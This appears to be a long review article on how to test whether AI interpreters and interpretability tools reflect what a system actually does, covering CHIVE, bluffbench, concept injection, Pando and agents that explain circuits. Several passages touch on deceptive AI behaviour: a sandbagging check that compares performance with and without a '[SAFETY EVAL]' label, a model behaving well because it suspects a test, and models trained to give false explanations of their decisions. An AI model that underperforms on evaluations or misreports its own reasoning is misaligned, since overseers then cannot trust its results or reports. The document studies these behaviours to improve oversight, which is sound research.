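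Karvonen and colleagues add in a blog post about the paper that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Anthropic's safety reports on new models use the same kinds of tool to study more sophisticated behaviour, often to establish what a model believed. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable, but recommend treating causal claims based on them as suggestive. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's reports don't show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

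In a comment included with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the post, one of the paper's authors makes a stronger case for the tools. He calls CHIVE a fair test that lowered his opinion of them, but says he was always more optimistic about settings where changing the input is impractical. For instance, a model might refrain from serious harm because it suspects a test. Researchers would struggle to build a realistic scenario in which it could kill someone, so its internals might be the best available evidence. This is a good reason not to generalise the result to every use of the tools, but it isn't evidence that they work in those settings, where no measured outcome would reveal an error.

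Another defence is that the tools suggest hypotheses, which researchers can test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four case studies from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the rhyming couplet. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the cause that the NLA had revealed was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Both models were trained before the NLA paper appeared, though their training data may have included the earlier report of planning in the same couplet.

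### The regress objection

CHIVE's criteria also had authors, which raises a general objection to held-out criteria:

1. Somebody has to choose the criterion.
2. That person may share the builder's expectations.
3. A person who shares them may choose a criterion that the expected interpretation would pass even if it were false.

Passing such a test would prove little, because somebody has to choose the criterion. If the builder adds another criterion to check the first, somebody has to choose that one too, and so on without end.

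Expectations can influence which question someone asks, as the objection says. At the lake, a builder who is sure of cooperation under threat may ask whether the stock will stay at 1,000 if nobody disturbs it. It will, but it would with habitual agents too, so the test can't distinguish the two interpretations. If she instead asks about the catch in round 4, her belief can't make habitual agents take 240 fish. The regress stops at a question whose answer differs between the rival interpretations and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Three common safeguards each help with part of this.

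*Advance registration* means recording the criterion, the pass mark and the planned analysis before seeing any results. It stops the builder from trying several criteria and reporting only those that pass, which would weaken the evidence just as rerunning the interpreter until it agrees with her would. But registration doesn't fix a criterion that is biased or that fails to separate good interpretations from bad ones.

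Before the experiments begin, CHIVE fixes the question that identifies a behaviour, so the investigator can't redefine the behaviour to suit the results. But Opus writes the question after reading the answers in which it found the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also revised the screening instructions repeatedly until the flagged behaviours seemed interesting enough, so their judgement influenced which behaviours were tested. They removed claims with vague causes too, although the tools did no better on the full set of 4,433.

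An independent party can choose the criterion without knowing which answer the builder wants. This keeps the builder's personal stake out of the choice, but not assumptions that both parties share. In CHIVE, Claude models flagged the behaviours, designed the experiments and classified the answers. Replacing the predictor with GPT-5.5 or Gemini tested whether the result depended on using Claude as the predictor, but the claims still came from Claude.

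The authors were not independent of the tools either. All four had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on NLAs. If their expectations had shaped the test, the tools would probably have done well. They didn't, which makes the result more credible and shows that a test need not favour the views of the people who design it.

Measured outcomes give the most direct answer to the objection, but few are completely free of interpretation, though the fish count comes close. CHIVE's rates depend on Sonnet's judgement of whether each answer shows the behaviour. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), a proposal from the AI research organisation Transluce, would express questions about a model as computer code that produces the answer when run. Its sample program for *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming) gives a model tasks with and without the label "[SAFETY EVAL]". Another model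 rates the technical skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label.

Transluce argues that data produced this way can never be wrong, since they record what happened when the code ran. That is true of the rating gap, but calling the gap sandbagging is still an interpretation. The gap could also arise because the label makes the model more cautious or because the rater prefers a different style. The code shows which label, rater and threshold were used, so a sceptic can change any of them and run it again.

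The builder of the lake simulation can use all three safeguards. She gives a colleague the two candidate rules without saying which she favours, and the colleague proposes the test in which one agent takes 12 fish. They write down each rule's prediction for the group's total catch, 200 fish for one and 240 for the other, before running the simulation. The group takes 240, as the rule of cooperation under threat predicts.

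Both of them could still be wrong. The extra catch in round 3 left 798 fish, which grew back to only 997.5. Agents that ignored one another and took 12 whenever the stock was below 1,000 would also have taken 240. Adding 2.5 fish before round 4 would distinguish this rule from cooperation under threat, but neither would think to run that test without having considered the rule.

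## Changing the system while keeping the framing fixed

The colleague's test at the lake checked one interpretation. To check whether the interpreter tracks the system, the builder can change the system, keep the prompt the same, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

She also needs runs in which the answer should stay the same. An interpreter that reports a collapse for every log would catch every collapse she caused, so she has to count its false alarms on unaltered runs. And she should try alterations that don't matter, such as renumbering the agents, because an interpreter may react to anything unfamiliar in a log.

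An interpreter that misses an obvious change will probably miss subtler ones of the same kind, but catching the obvious change is little evidence that it would catch those. How much passing a test shows therefore depends on what the researcher changed. Researchers have given interpreters data that contradict their expectations, hidden which system the data come from, set a model's internal state, and replaced a trained network with a random one.

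### Plots that contradict expectations

The statistical language R comes with an example dataset called mtcars, a small table of car models. Cars with more horsepower generally travel fewer miles per gallon. Couch and Altman (2025), in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see*, secretly replaced each car's horsepower with the highest horsepower in the table minus its own. This reverses the order of the cars, so a plot of fuel economy against horsepower slopes up instead of down. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote code to plot the altered data, received the plot and described it. In the answers that Couch and Altman reproduce, all three reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower rises.

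The plot comes from bluffbench, a test that uses 11 well-known datasets that Couch and Altman altered and 13 invented datasets whose names suggest a relationship that the data don't show. The two ran each model three times on every dataset.

One invented dataset lists students' weekly study hours and exam scores. Hours and scores are essentially uncorrelated, but students who studied for 20 to 25 hours did far better than everyone else. The models did better on the invented datasets, and all three mentioned this cluster in the reproduced answers. Claude still added that students who studied more scored slightly better on average. Couch and Altman also found the results on this part discouraging, comparing them to those of a data scientist with only an even chance of spotting the cluster.

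A model might fail this test simply because it is bad at reading plots. Altman and Couch (2026) checked for this in *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, datasets with uninformative names, such as "x" and "y", so that the models would have few expectations about the data. The table shows how often the models described the pattern correctly.

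| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrote the code and saw the plot | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| Model saw only the plot | 100% | 87% | 97% |

The same models failed when they recognised the data. In an altered table of diamond prices, larger diamonds cost less than smaller ones, but no model ever reported this. They all described the usual rise in price with size. That description would have been correct for the original table, so someone who tested the models only on that table would have concluded that they were reading the plot.

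Couch and Altman found in 2025 that telling a model to look at the plot without using prior knowledge made little difference. The 2026 follow-up tested a more elaborate instruction. The model first had to write a memo describing only the visual elements, as if it knew nothing about the subject and could not read the axis labels, and could then use everything it knew in its final interpretation. Accuracy on the invented datasets rose to 92%, which would be 36 of 39 answers if each of the 13 datasets again had three runs. On the altered well-known datasets, neither the memo nor any other remedy improved accuracy.

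One of those other remedies shows that the error can arise even when the model has a correct description of the plot. Altman and Couch gave the plot to a second copy of the model, without the conversation and with instructions to ignore the labels. Its descriptions were fairly accurate, and it correctly reported that the altered diamond prices fell with size. The first copy received this description but doubted or ignored it and reported the rise it had expected. Inserting the description into the first copy's own answer raised the score, but mainly because the grader gave credit for the inserted text.

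Altman and Couch point out that ignoring prior knowledge altogether would be a poor general policy, because an analyst needs the axis labels and may need to recognise that a surprising plot comes from faulty data. A good answer about the altered cars would report that the plot slopes up and add that this contradicts what is known about cars. The builder at the lake can first ask what the log records and then ask what the interpreter concludes from it.

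The altered datasets are an extreme case because the models had probably seen the originals many times in training, whereas the builder's log has never been published. The invented datasets are closer to her situation, since a model has only a general expectation to overcome. But passing both parts would show only that a model can report a plotted relationship between two variables when it starkly conflicts with what the model expects. Ordinary surprises are often weaker, such as a trend half as steep as expected, and bluffbench doesn't test whether a model would notice those.

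### A disguised Lunar Lander

A researcher can try to hide a system's identity from an interpreter instead of contradicting what the interpreter has learned about the system. The system itself stays the same, so an interpreter that relies on the data should give the same explanation as before.

Lunar Lander is a standard game for *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent has to land a spacecraft between two markers without tipping it over. At each step it receives eight numbers giving the craft's position, velocity, angle and rotation speed, and whether each leg is touching the ground. It then fires one of three engines or does nothing. The game is so well known that a language model could explain a failed landing by recalling a common reason why landers crash.

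For *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, an August 2026 workshop paper, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues collected 44 failed landings from the game Lunar Lander. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model the steps leading up to each failure and asked why the agent had failed. One prompt named the game, while the other left out every reference to it and reversed the representation of the craft's state.

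In the landing shown in the sample prompt, the craft was leaning at 0.51 radians, or about 29 degrees, at the start of the excerpt, and at 118 degrees when the agent received the penalty for crashing. An interpreter that knew which number was the angle could work out that the craft had rolled over, even without knowing the name of the game.

GPT-5 graded every explanation for six qualities, judging correctness by comparison with an explanation provided by a person. On average, hiding the game made the explanations by GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 less correct and DeepSeek-R1's more correct. All three models' explanations stayed about as good or improved on most of the other qualities, including helpfulness and conciseness. A builder who graded only helpfulness would therefore have missed the drop in correctness for two of the models.

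Suntharamoorthy and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on remembered knowledge of the game and DeepSeek-R1 relying more on the data. But the disguise may also have removed information that an interpreter needs, such as the fact that the craft is supposed to land upright, which helps to explain why an angle of 118 degrees is a failure. The reversal could also mislead a model that recognized the game. If the eight numbers appeared in reverse order and the model assumed the usual order, it would mistake the vertical speed for the angle. In the sample landing, it would read the angle as −0.25 radians and conclude that the craft had landed nearly upright.

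A model whose explanations stayed equally correct did not necessarily rely on the data either, because it might have recognised the game despite the disguise. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues suspect that their disguise was incomplete, since the scores changed only modestly. The grades are also somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 judged its own explanations as well as the other models', although one of the researchers reviewed all the judged explanations and found the grades mostly reliable.

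A stronger test would keep the name and change the physics, for example by swapping the effects of the two side engines. An interpreter that relied on memory would then give a wrong explanation, as in bluffbench, even though it still had all the information it needed. A researcher could separate reliance on memory from the loss of useful context by testing both versions of the physics with both versions of the prompt.

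### Injecting a concept into a model's activations

When a model reports on its own state, researchers can change that state by altering the activations directly and leaving the text the same. This avoids the ambiguity in Szeider's study, where a tool's description could have affected either the state or the report.

Anthropic did this in the experiments of 2025 that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes. The method, *concept injection*, has three steps:

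1. The researchers record a model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "bread". They subtract its average activations for other words, which leaves a vector that represents the word.
2. They explain to the model that they may inject a thought into its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On some trials they add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model processes the question and answers it. On control trials they add nothing.

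With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and identified the word in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 control trials, none of the ordinary Claude models reported an injected thought, but some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests gave many false alarms.

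These two rates make a report much more informative than the lack of one. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so a correct report multiplies the odds of an injection by at least 0.20/0.03, or nearly 7. No report multiplies them by about 0.80. If half of all trials contain an injection, the probability of one falls only from 50% to 44% when Opus 4.1 doesn't report it.

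To test whether injected vectors made the model say "yes" to anything, the researchers injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". They found no increase in "yes" answers. Random vectors had an effect only at greater strength, and even then the model detected them in just 9 of 100 trials, so a nonspecific disturbance was not enough to produce the usual result.

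The wording of the question also matters because a model may name an injected concept without having registered anything about its own state. Suppose researchers inject a vector for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the vector makes that word more likely. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* therefore adds two criteria to accuracy and grounding. First, the state must influence the report internally, so the model can't be inferring the state from words it has already produced. Second, the report must come from a representation of the state, not from the vector making the word more likely. Asking whether the model detects a thought indirectly tests the second criterion, since the model has to answer "yes" before it names the word.

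The explanation in the prompt evidently helps. When the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested the model had recognised the injected concept. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so it can't explain the difference between the two conditions. However, the 20% success rate comes from trials in which the prompt told the model what to look for.

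Parts of a successful report may also be made up. In one trial, the researchers injected a vector for text in capital letters. Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with shouting but also called it overly intense, and the experiment doesn't establish whether that was true. In another experiment, the researchers forced the model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to. It normally called the word an accident. When they also injected "bread" into its activations from before the answer, it accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for choosing it. The injection changed its claim about intention, but the reason it gave was false because the researchers had forced the answer.

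Later work suggests that a model's answers understate what it detects. According to the summary in Martorell's *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models* (2026), *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a model's activations can reveal that it detected an earlier injection even when the model denies it in its answer. One of the documents in *Latent Introspection* argues that models can access their earlier internal states and includes the abstract of Anthropic's study. Such a document makes a prompt heavily leading, so a researcher who uses it has to measure the false-alarm rate with the same document in the prompt.

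*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* ties reports more closely to particular changes. It keeps the visible text fixed and varies the position of the injection, and the model has to report where the injection occurred. An interpreter with access only to the text would have to guess. The study also identifies two internal components that change the reports when altered. One, a gate, influences whether the model reports an intervention, and the other, a router, influences which position it reports.

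This makes it harder to dismiss the reports as text that happened to be correct, but the states are still artificial. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* acknowledges that models never encounter injected vectors in training and that the method may therefore misrepresent how well they introspect in natural settings. A model could detect an injected vector because it doesn't fit the context, yet be unable to report a state that arose normally and does fit.

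### Ratings over ten turns of conversation

Martorell examined states that nobody had planted. He generated 40 ten-turn conversations between a simulated user and a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on everyday topics such as planning meals or negotiating a job offer. After each turn, he asked the model to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was. He asked each question on a separate copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings.

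For comparison, he built a probe for each state by computing a direction in activation space, as Noël did. For wellbeing, he contrasted the model's answers to neutral questions when it was told to sound sad with its answers when it was told to sound happy. The probe score for a turn is taken before the model receives the rating question, and it measures how far the activations from the model's last reply lie along the direction.

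The ratings at first seemed nearly useless because the model gave the same rating for focus in every conversation from the fourth turn to the tenth. The cause was *greedy decoding*, which always outputs the most probable token. The model assigns a probability to each of the ten digits before it outputs one, but greedy decoding keeps only the most probable digit and discards the probabilities.

Suppose that early in a conversation the model gives a 6 a probability of 10%, a 7 a probability of 60% and an 8 a probability of 30%. By the end these have become 5%, 50% and 45%. Greedy decoding outputs 7 both times. Martorell instead calculated the expected rating,

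E = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9),

which in this example rises from 7.2 to 7.4. A shift that is too small to change the most likely digit therefore still appears in the expected rating.

He also tested causation by adding each direction to the activations at strengths from −4 to +4. The table shows how the expected ratings compared with the probes and how far the ratings moved between −4 and +4.

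| State | Correlation with probe | Probe over ten turns | Rating over ten turns | Shift when altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.76 | rises | rises | 2.0 points |
| Wellbeing | 0.68 | flat | rises | 1.5 points |
| Impulsivity | 0.51 | no clear trend | falls | 0.5 points |
| Focus | 0.40 | rises | rises | 3.2 points |

Random directions correlated with the ratings at between −0.11 and 0.17, so the match is specific to the probes. For every state except focus, the correlation across conversations was already significant at the first turn, so the match isn't just the result of two quantities drifting upwards together. But the ratings are less convincing as a record of change over time, since their average trend clearly matched the probe's for only two of the four states.

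The relationship between the ratings and the probes also changed during the conversations. By the tenth turn, it was stronger for wellbeing, interest and focus, but weaker for impulsivity. A builder who validates an interpreter on the opening rounds of a simulation therefore can't assume it will be equally reliable later.

One of Martorell's March 2026 results needs correcting. He used entropy to measure how varied the ratings were, and reported 3.1 to 3.7 bits for expected ratings and 0.03 to 1.1 bits for greedy ones. Ten categories can have at most 3.32 bits of entropy, so he must have divided the expected ratings into more than ten, which inflates the difference. A later version of the study, with eight models and 100 conversations, uses the same ten categories throughout. It reports 0.85 to 1.54 bits for expected ratings, 0.53 to 1.06 for greedy ones, and 0.87 to 1.69 for digits sampled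 at random from the model's distribution.

In that version, expected ratings still correlated more strongly with the probes than greedy ratings did, at 0.44 against 0.35 for wellbeing. But for focus and impulsivity the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.10. The later version builds its probes differently and reads the activations at a different point, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. They do suggest that the strong correlations from the 3-billion-parameter model may not be typical.

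Even a high correlation wouldn't show what the ratings describe. The probe is itself an interpretation, built from the difference between sad-sounding and happy-sounding text, and the model could rate its happiness by the tone of its earlier replies, as an outside reader would. Altering the activations while keeping the conversation the same rules out a rating based on the text alone, but not a general change in outlook. If adding the happy direction also raised the model's rating of how happy the user seems, the shift in its self-rating would be weak evidence that it was reporting on itself.

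If all the agents take 12 from the lake, the stock falls slowly at first. An interpreter that must answer "stable" or "collapsing" may say "stable" each time, even if its probability for that word is already falling. The builder should compare the probabilities, or ask for an estimate of the stock, before she decides that the interpreter missed the decline.

### Networks that have learned nothing

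A method that finds learned concepts in networks should find fewer of them in a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Unlike the noise test by Haklay and colleagues, which scrambled an agent's evidence about a network, this test uses genuine evidence from an untrained network.

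Heap and colleagues used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of each of these versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights that have the same average and variance as the trained ones, either with or without the trained vectors for individual tokens;
- the model as it was before its first step of training;
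- a control, in which the trained model receives a new random vector every time a token occurs, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then described a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder. As with Delphi, each description's score depended on how well the model could use it to recognise tokens that activate the feature. The researchers summarised the scores as an AUROC.

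In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. The gap between trained and random was wider in the smallest models. The autoencoders also often had similar reconstruction scores on the trained and random versions. A high average score therefore doesn't establish that the descriptions are about anything the network learned.

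The descriptions of random networks need not be false. A random network still converts the same word into much the same activations each time, so a feature can respond to the word "river", and a description that says so will score well. The control is near chance because it removes this regularity. Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random weights can preserve structure. Suppose an activation *x* is a mixture of a few active causes *z*, so that *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying it by random weights *W* gives

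*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*,

which is a different mixture of the same few causes. A sparse autoencoder could recover them from either mixture. Their experiments with small artificial networks suggest that random networks might also make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which explanation matters more.

The trained networks differed from the random ones in the kind of features they had. For each feature, the researchers calculated the share *pₜ* of its total activation that fell on each token *t*, and then computed the entropy −Σ *pₜ* log *pₜ*. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, and stayed lower in random networks. It was also high in the meaningless control, so it doesn't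 measure abstraction by itself, but combining it with the description scores separated networks that the scores alone did not.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites the same paper under an earlier title, "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers". The earlier title fits the results as well as the current one. The autoencoders may have described the random networks faithfully, in which case the mistake would be to treat the score as evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming autoencoders capture only what a random network contains.

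The outcome depends on which random network a researcher uses for comparison. The untrained models resembled the trained ones less than the re-randomised models did, possibly because training changes the overall size of the weights. A researcher who compared a trained model only with its untrained version could mistake this difference in scale for evidence of learned concepts. The outcome also depends on the subject matter. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Such a gap shows that training affected the features as a group, but not that any particular description is correct.

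A builder could adapt the comparison to a verbalizer by giving it activations from a randomised copy of the target. A random network has no plan to end a couplet with "rabbit", so any description that mentions a plan is wrong. If the verbalizer wrote about plans as often as it does for the trained target, she could not treat such statements as evidence of planning. If it produced gibberish, she would learn less, because the verbalizer was not trained on anything like a random network's activations and might still describe plans in a trained network that had none.

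## Testing interpreters on synthetic systems with known rules

A random network can expose false claims about plans, but it offers no true claim for comparison. A *synthetic system* does, because somebody built it to follow a chosen rule. A researcher can then compare an interpretation with the rule itself instead of with an expert's opinion. The test has four steps:

1. Plant a rule, by writing it into a simulation's code or by training a network to follow it.
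2. Verify that the system follows the rule, since training can fail.
3. Give the interpreter data from the system, but not the rule.
4. Score the interpretation against the rule, for instance by using it to predict what the system does with new inputs.

A good test also has to meet three requirements:

- The interpreter can't guess the rule from names or context.
- Wrong but plausible rules are available, so a vague or conventional answer can fail.
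- Some of the systems contain no rule of the kind the question asks about.

The builder at the lake can meet all three. In each round, her program picks one agent at random to take 12 fish. The other 19 take 10 each, or 11 each if agent 7 took 12 in the previous round. She refills the lake to 1,000 after every round so the stock gives no clue. She chose agent 7 by lottery and gave it no special name. An interpreter might have guessed the rule without the log if she had called the agent "the captain" or planted a familiar story about shared resources, such as cooperation under threat. The log also has to rule out plausible alternatives, such as a reaction to agent 8 or a larger catch every twentieth round. In half of her simulations there is no trigger, and the other 19 agents take 11 each in about one round in 20, at random. She asks the same question every time: which agent's catch, if any,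 do the others react to?

Suppose an interpreter always names the agent that most often took 12 just before the others took 11. Given a long log, it will be right in every simulation that has a trigger and wrong in the rest. It scores 50% on the whole set, but would have scored 100% if the builder had planted a trigger in every simulation.

### Functions with known rules

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) used an early form of this test. It contains more than 2,000 small functions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The interpreter could not read a function's code, but could call the function on inputs it chose. Some of the numeric functions returned random values within one interval, and the prompt told the interpreter to describe such an interval if it found one. Most functions had no such interval, so the interpreter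 could also make a mistake by reporting one.

Another language model tested each description by using it to pick which of three input-output pairs came from the described function. The other two pairs came from different functions, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. GPT-4 scored 0.82 on this test for functions that manipulate text, but only 0.23 when it had to write code that reproduced the same functions exactly. A loose description can be enough to rule out two unrelated functions, so the wrong alternatives need to be similar to the right one.

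On FIND, GPT-4 was the best of the four models tested, but it failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The smaller Llama-2 models often made up outputs instead of calling the function. These models are long out of date, so FIND matters now mainly for its design. It tests only what an interpreter can learn from inputs and outputs, so testing a tool that reads a network's internals requires a network that has learned the rule.

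### Pando's 720 models

Zhong and colleagues built Pando, discussed earlier, to test such tools. Each of its models makes one kind of yes-or-no decision: whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. The input has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, colour and price. The planted rule is a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of these fields. A tree of depth 1 might output yes for every used car. A tree of depth 4 checks four fields before each decision and has 16 endpoints.

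The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They phrased the examples in about 1,000 ways and tested the models in a format not used in training. They kept a model only if it followed its rule in more than 95% of new cases. They ended up with 720 models, 20 for each combination of decision, depth and type of explanation.

The type of explanation distinguishes Pando from earlier tests. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third learned only to decide. The rest learned to decide correctly but explain their decisions by a false rule that used entirely different fields.

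This design addresses the elicitation confounder, the possibility that prompting alone would have revealed what a tool seems to find. In Pando, a researcher knows how reliable the model's own explanation is and can compare each tool with that explanation.

For each model, an agent received ten of the model's decisions and, in some conditions, one other source of information. GPT-5.1 wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other cases. To get an explanation, the researchers started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue. The gradient method calculates how much a small change in each input token's vector would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching (RelP) refines this method by changing how the calculation passes back through the network. The circuit tracer maps how features influence one another. The table shows the percentage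 of decisions that the agent predicted correctly, with 90% margins of error of about two points.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
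| Circuit tracer | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. RelP added 6.4 points over the ten decisions alone, and asking added 8.8. A researcher who had not thought to ask would have credited the model's internals with the 6.4-point gain.

When explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added roughly 3 to 5 points, and the other tools did not reliably help. RelP's lead was about 10 points when the agent received only three decisions, and shrank with more decisions.

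The results of a program that read neither internals nor explanations make these gains harder to interpret. The program generated 200,000 possible trees, discarded those that contradicted the ten decisions, and predicted by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations. On models with false explanations, it scored 78.5% and RelP scored 78.7%. Some of RelP's advantage over GPT-5.1 alone may therefore come from making up for GPT-5.1's imperfect use of the ten decisions. However, the program had an unusual advantage because its design correctly assumed that the rule was a tree.

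RelP was clearly better at identifying which fields the rule used. Zhong and colleagues measured this with an F1 score, which falls when an agent names wrong fields or misses right ones. On models without explanations, RelP scored 78.4%, compared with 68.0% for the tree-voting program and 61.6% for GPT-5.1 with only the ten decisions. Knowing the fields was not always enough to predict decisions. At depth 4, accuracy was only 57% to 61% for every tool, partly because ten decisions can't cover 16 endpoints.

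### What a field is and whether it matters

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues examined the scores each tool assigned to fields in 80 car-buying models. They used the five fields with only two possible values, such as colour and condition. They calculated how much of the variance in the scores they could explain by knowing which field was scored, how much more by also knowing its value, and how much more by also knowing whether the rule used the field.

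| Tool | Which field | Field's value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was scored, rather than on whether the model's rule used it. Colour averaged −3.7 in models whose rule used it, while price averaged −1.7 in models whose rule ignored it. An agent that trusted the higher score would therefore choose a price the rule ignored over a colour it used. RelP ranked the two correctly, giving colour 10.0 when the rule used it and price 7.3 when the rule ignored it.

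The logit lens scores may accurately reflect that the network is processing the price of a car, but they can't track the planted rule because they hardly change when it does. The version of the sparse autoencoder scores used in the main test depended on neither the field nor the rule. Other ways of selecting features made the scores depend on the field, but not on the rule.

Each tool's result in this analysis depends on how the researchers turned its output into a score. For the autoencoders, they counted features whose written descriptions mention a field, so they could miss a relevant feature that was badly described. They also looked for better ways to use the tools by having Claude Code try 78 versions of the agent over about 25 hours. The best version predicted decisions only one or two points better than RelP. Claude Code found no new kind of signal, though an automated search can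 miss one.

### Agents that explain circuits

Pando tests whether a tool helps recover a whole rule. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can explain what each part of a circuit does. Its ground truth comes from RASP, a programming language whose instructions match operations that a language model's architecture can perform. A compiler turns a RASP program into a network, so researchers can read the program to find out what each component of the network does. Compiled networks have unnatural weights, so those in an earlier benchmark, InterpBench, were retrained to look more like ordinary networks while keeping each component's job.

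Khan and colleagues used 84 of these networks and labelled the 163 components in their circuits. One network calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so the input "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2 and 1/3. One component marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. Khan and colleagues left out the IOI task because Haklay and colleagues had found that an agent may remember the published answer.

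The HyVE agent receives the network, the location of the circuit and examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it records observations, proposes a hypothesis, plans an experiment and writes code to run it. If the result contradicts the hypothesis, the agent proposes another, up to three in all. Two language models graded its descriptions of the components and its account of the overall task, and the lower grade counted.

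| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component's role correct | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Description of component (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Overall task correct | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Soundness of planned test (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Code ran without error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |

The role scores look better than they are because there are only five roles and 72 of the 163 components have the same one, so an agent that always named that role would be right 44% of the time. The task scores are also hard to interpret because the examples alone may reveal the task. On 31 of the networks, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, which used the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did, although in four cases it never loaded the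 network. Testing a version of HyVE that received the examples but no network would show how much the task score depends on the circuit.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. People rated a sample of 17 components, and the first hypotheses of the three stronger models scored 1.94 out of 2 for how well they followed from the observations. The planned tests scored lower, as the table shows. A hypothesis only has to fit observations the agent already has, but a test has to cover everything the hypothesis claims, and its code has to run.

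In one case, an agent proposed that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier tokens. Its planned test altered the component's output at the spam words and switched off one neuron. This could show that the component matters for detecting spam, but not that it combines information from earlier tokens. In other cases the plan was sound but the code failed, often because of mismatched array dimensions or misused library functions. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but it left more components unresolved than the other two stronger models because barely half of its code ran.

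A high rating means only that a hypothesis followed from what the agent had observed, so a highly rated hypothesis could still be false. Testing seemed to help, since the share of tasks that HyVE identified fell by 1 to 14 percentage points without it, depending on the model.

### From planted rules to learned ones

Pando's rules are short, its fields have names, and the agent is told which decision to explain. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes their negative results more worrying, because tools that fail in such favourable conditions are unlikely to work on harder problems.

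The strength of this argument depends on how often a tool that works on natural systems would fail on planted ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all tools work on natural systems, and that 95% of those tools pass a test with planted rules, as do 60% of the tools that don't work. A failure lowers the probability that a tool works from 50% to 11%, while a pass raises it only to 61%. If networks instead store planted rules in an unusual way, and only 70% of the working tools pass, a failure lowers the probability only to 43% and a pass raises it to 54%.

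Planted rules may be unlike the behaviour a model learns in ordinary training. Pando's fine-tuning left Gemma's original weights unchanged and trained small additions to two sets of weights in its attention layers, whereas ordinary training changes all of a model's weights over a much longer period. The sparse autoencoders and the circuit tracer also relied on features learned from the original Gemma, which may not include any for the new rule. Zhong and colleagues tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning to keep the model closer to the original, but this did not significantly help those tools.

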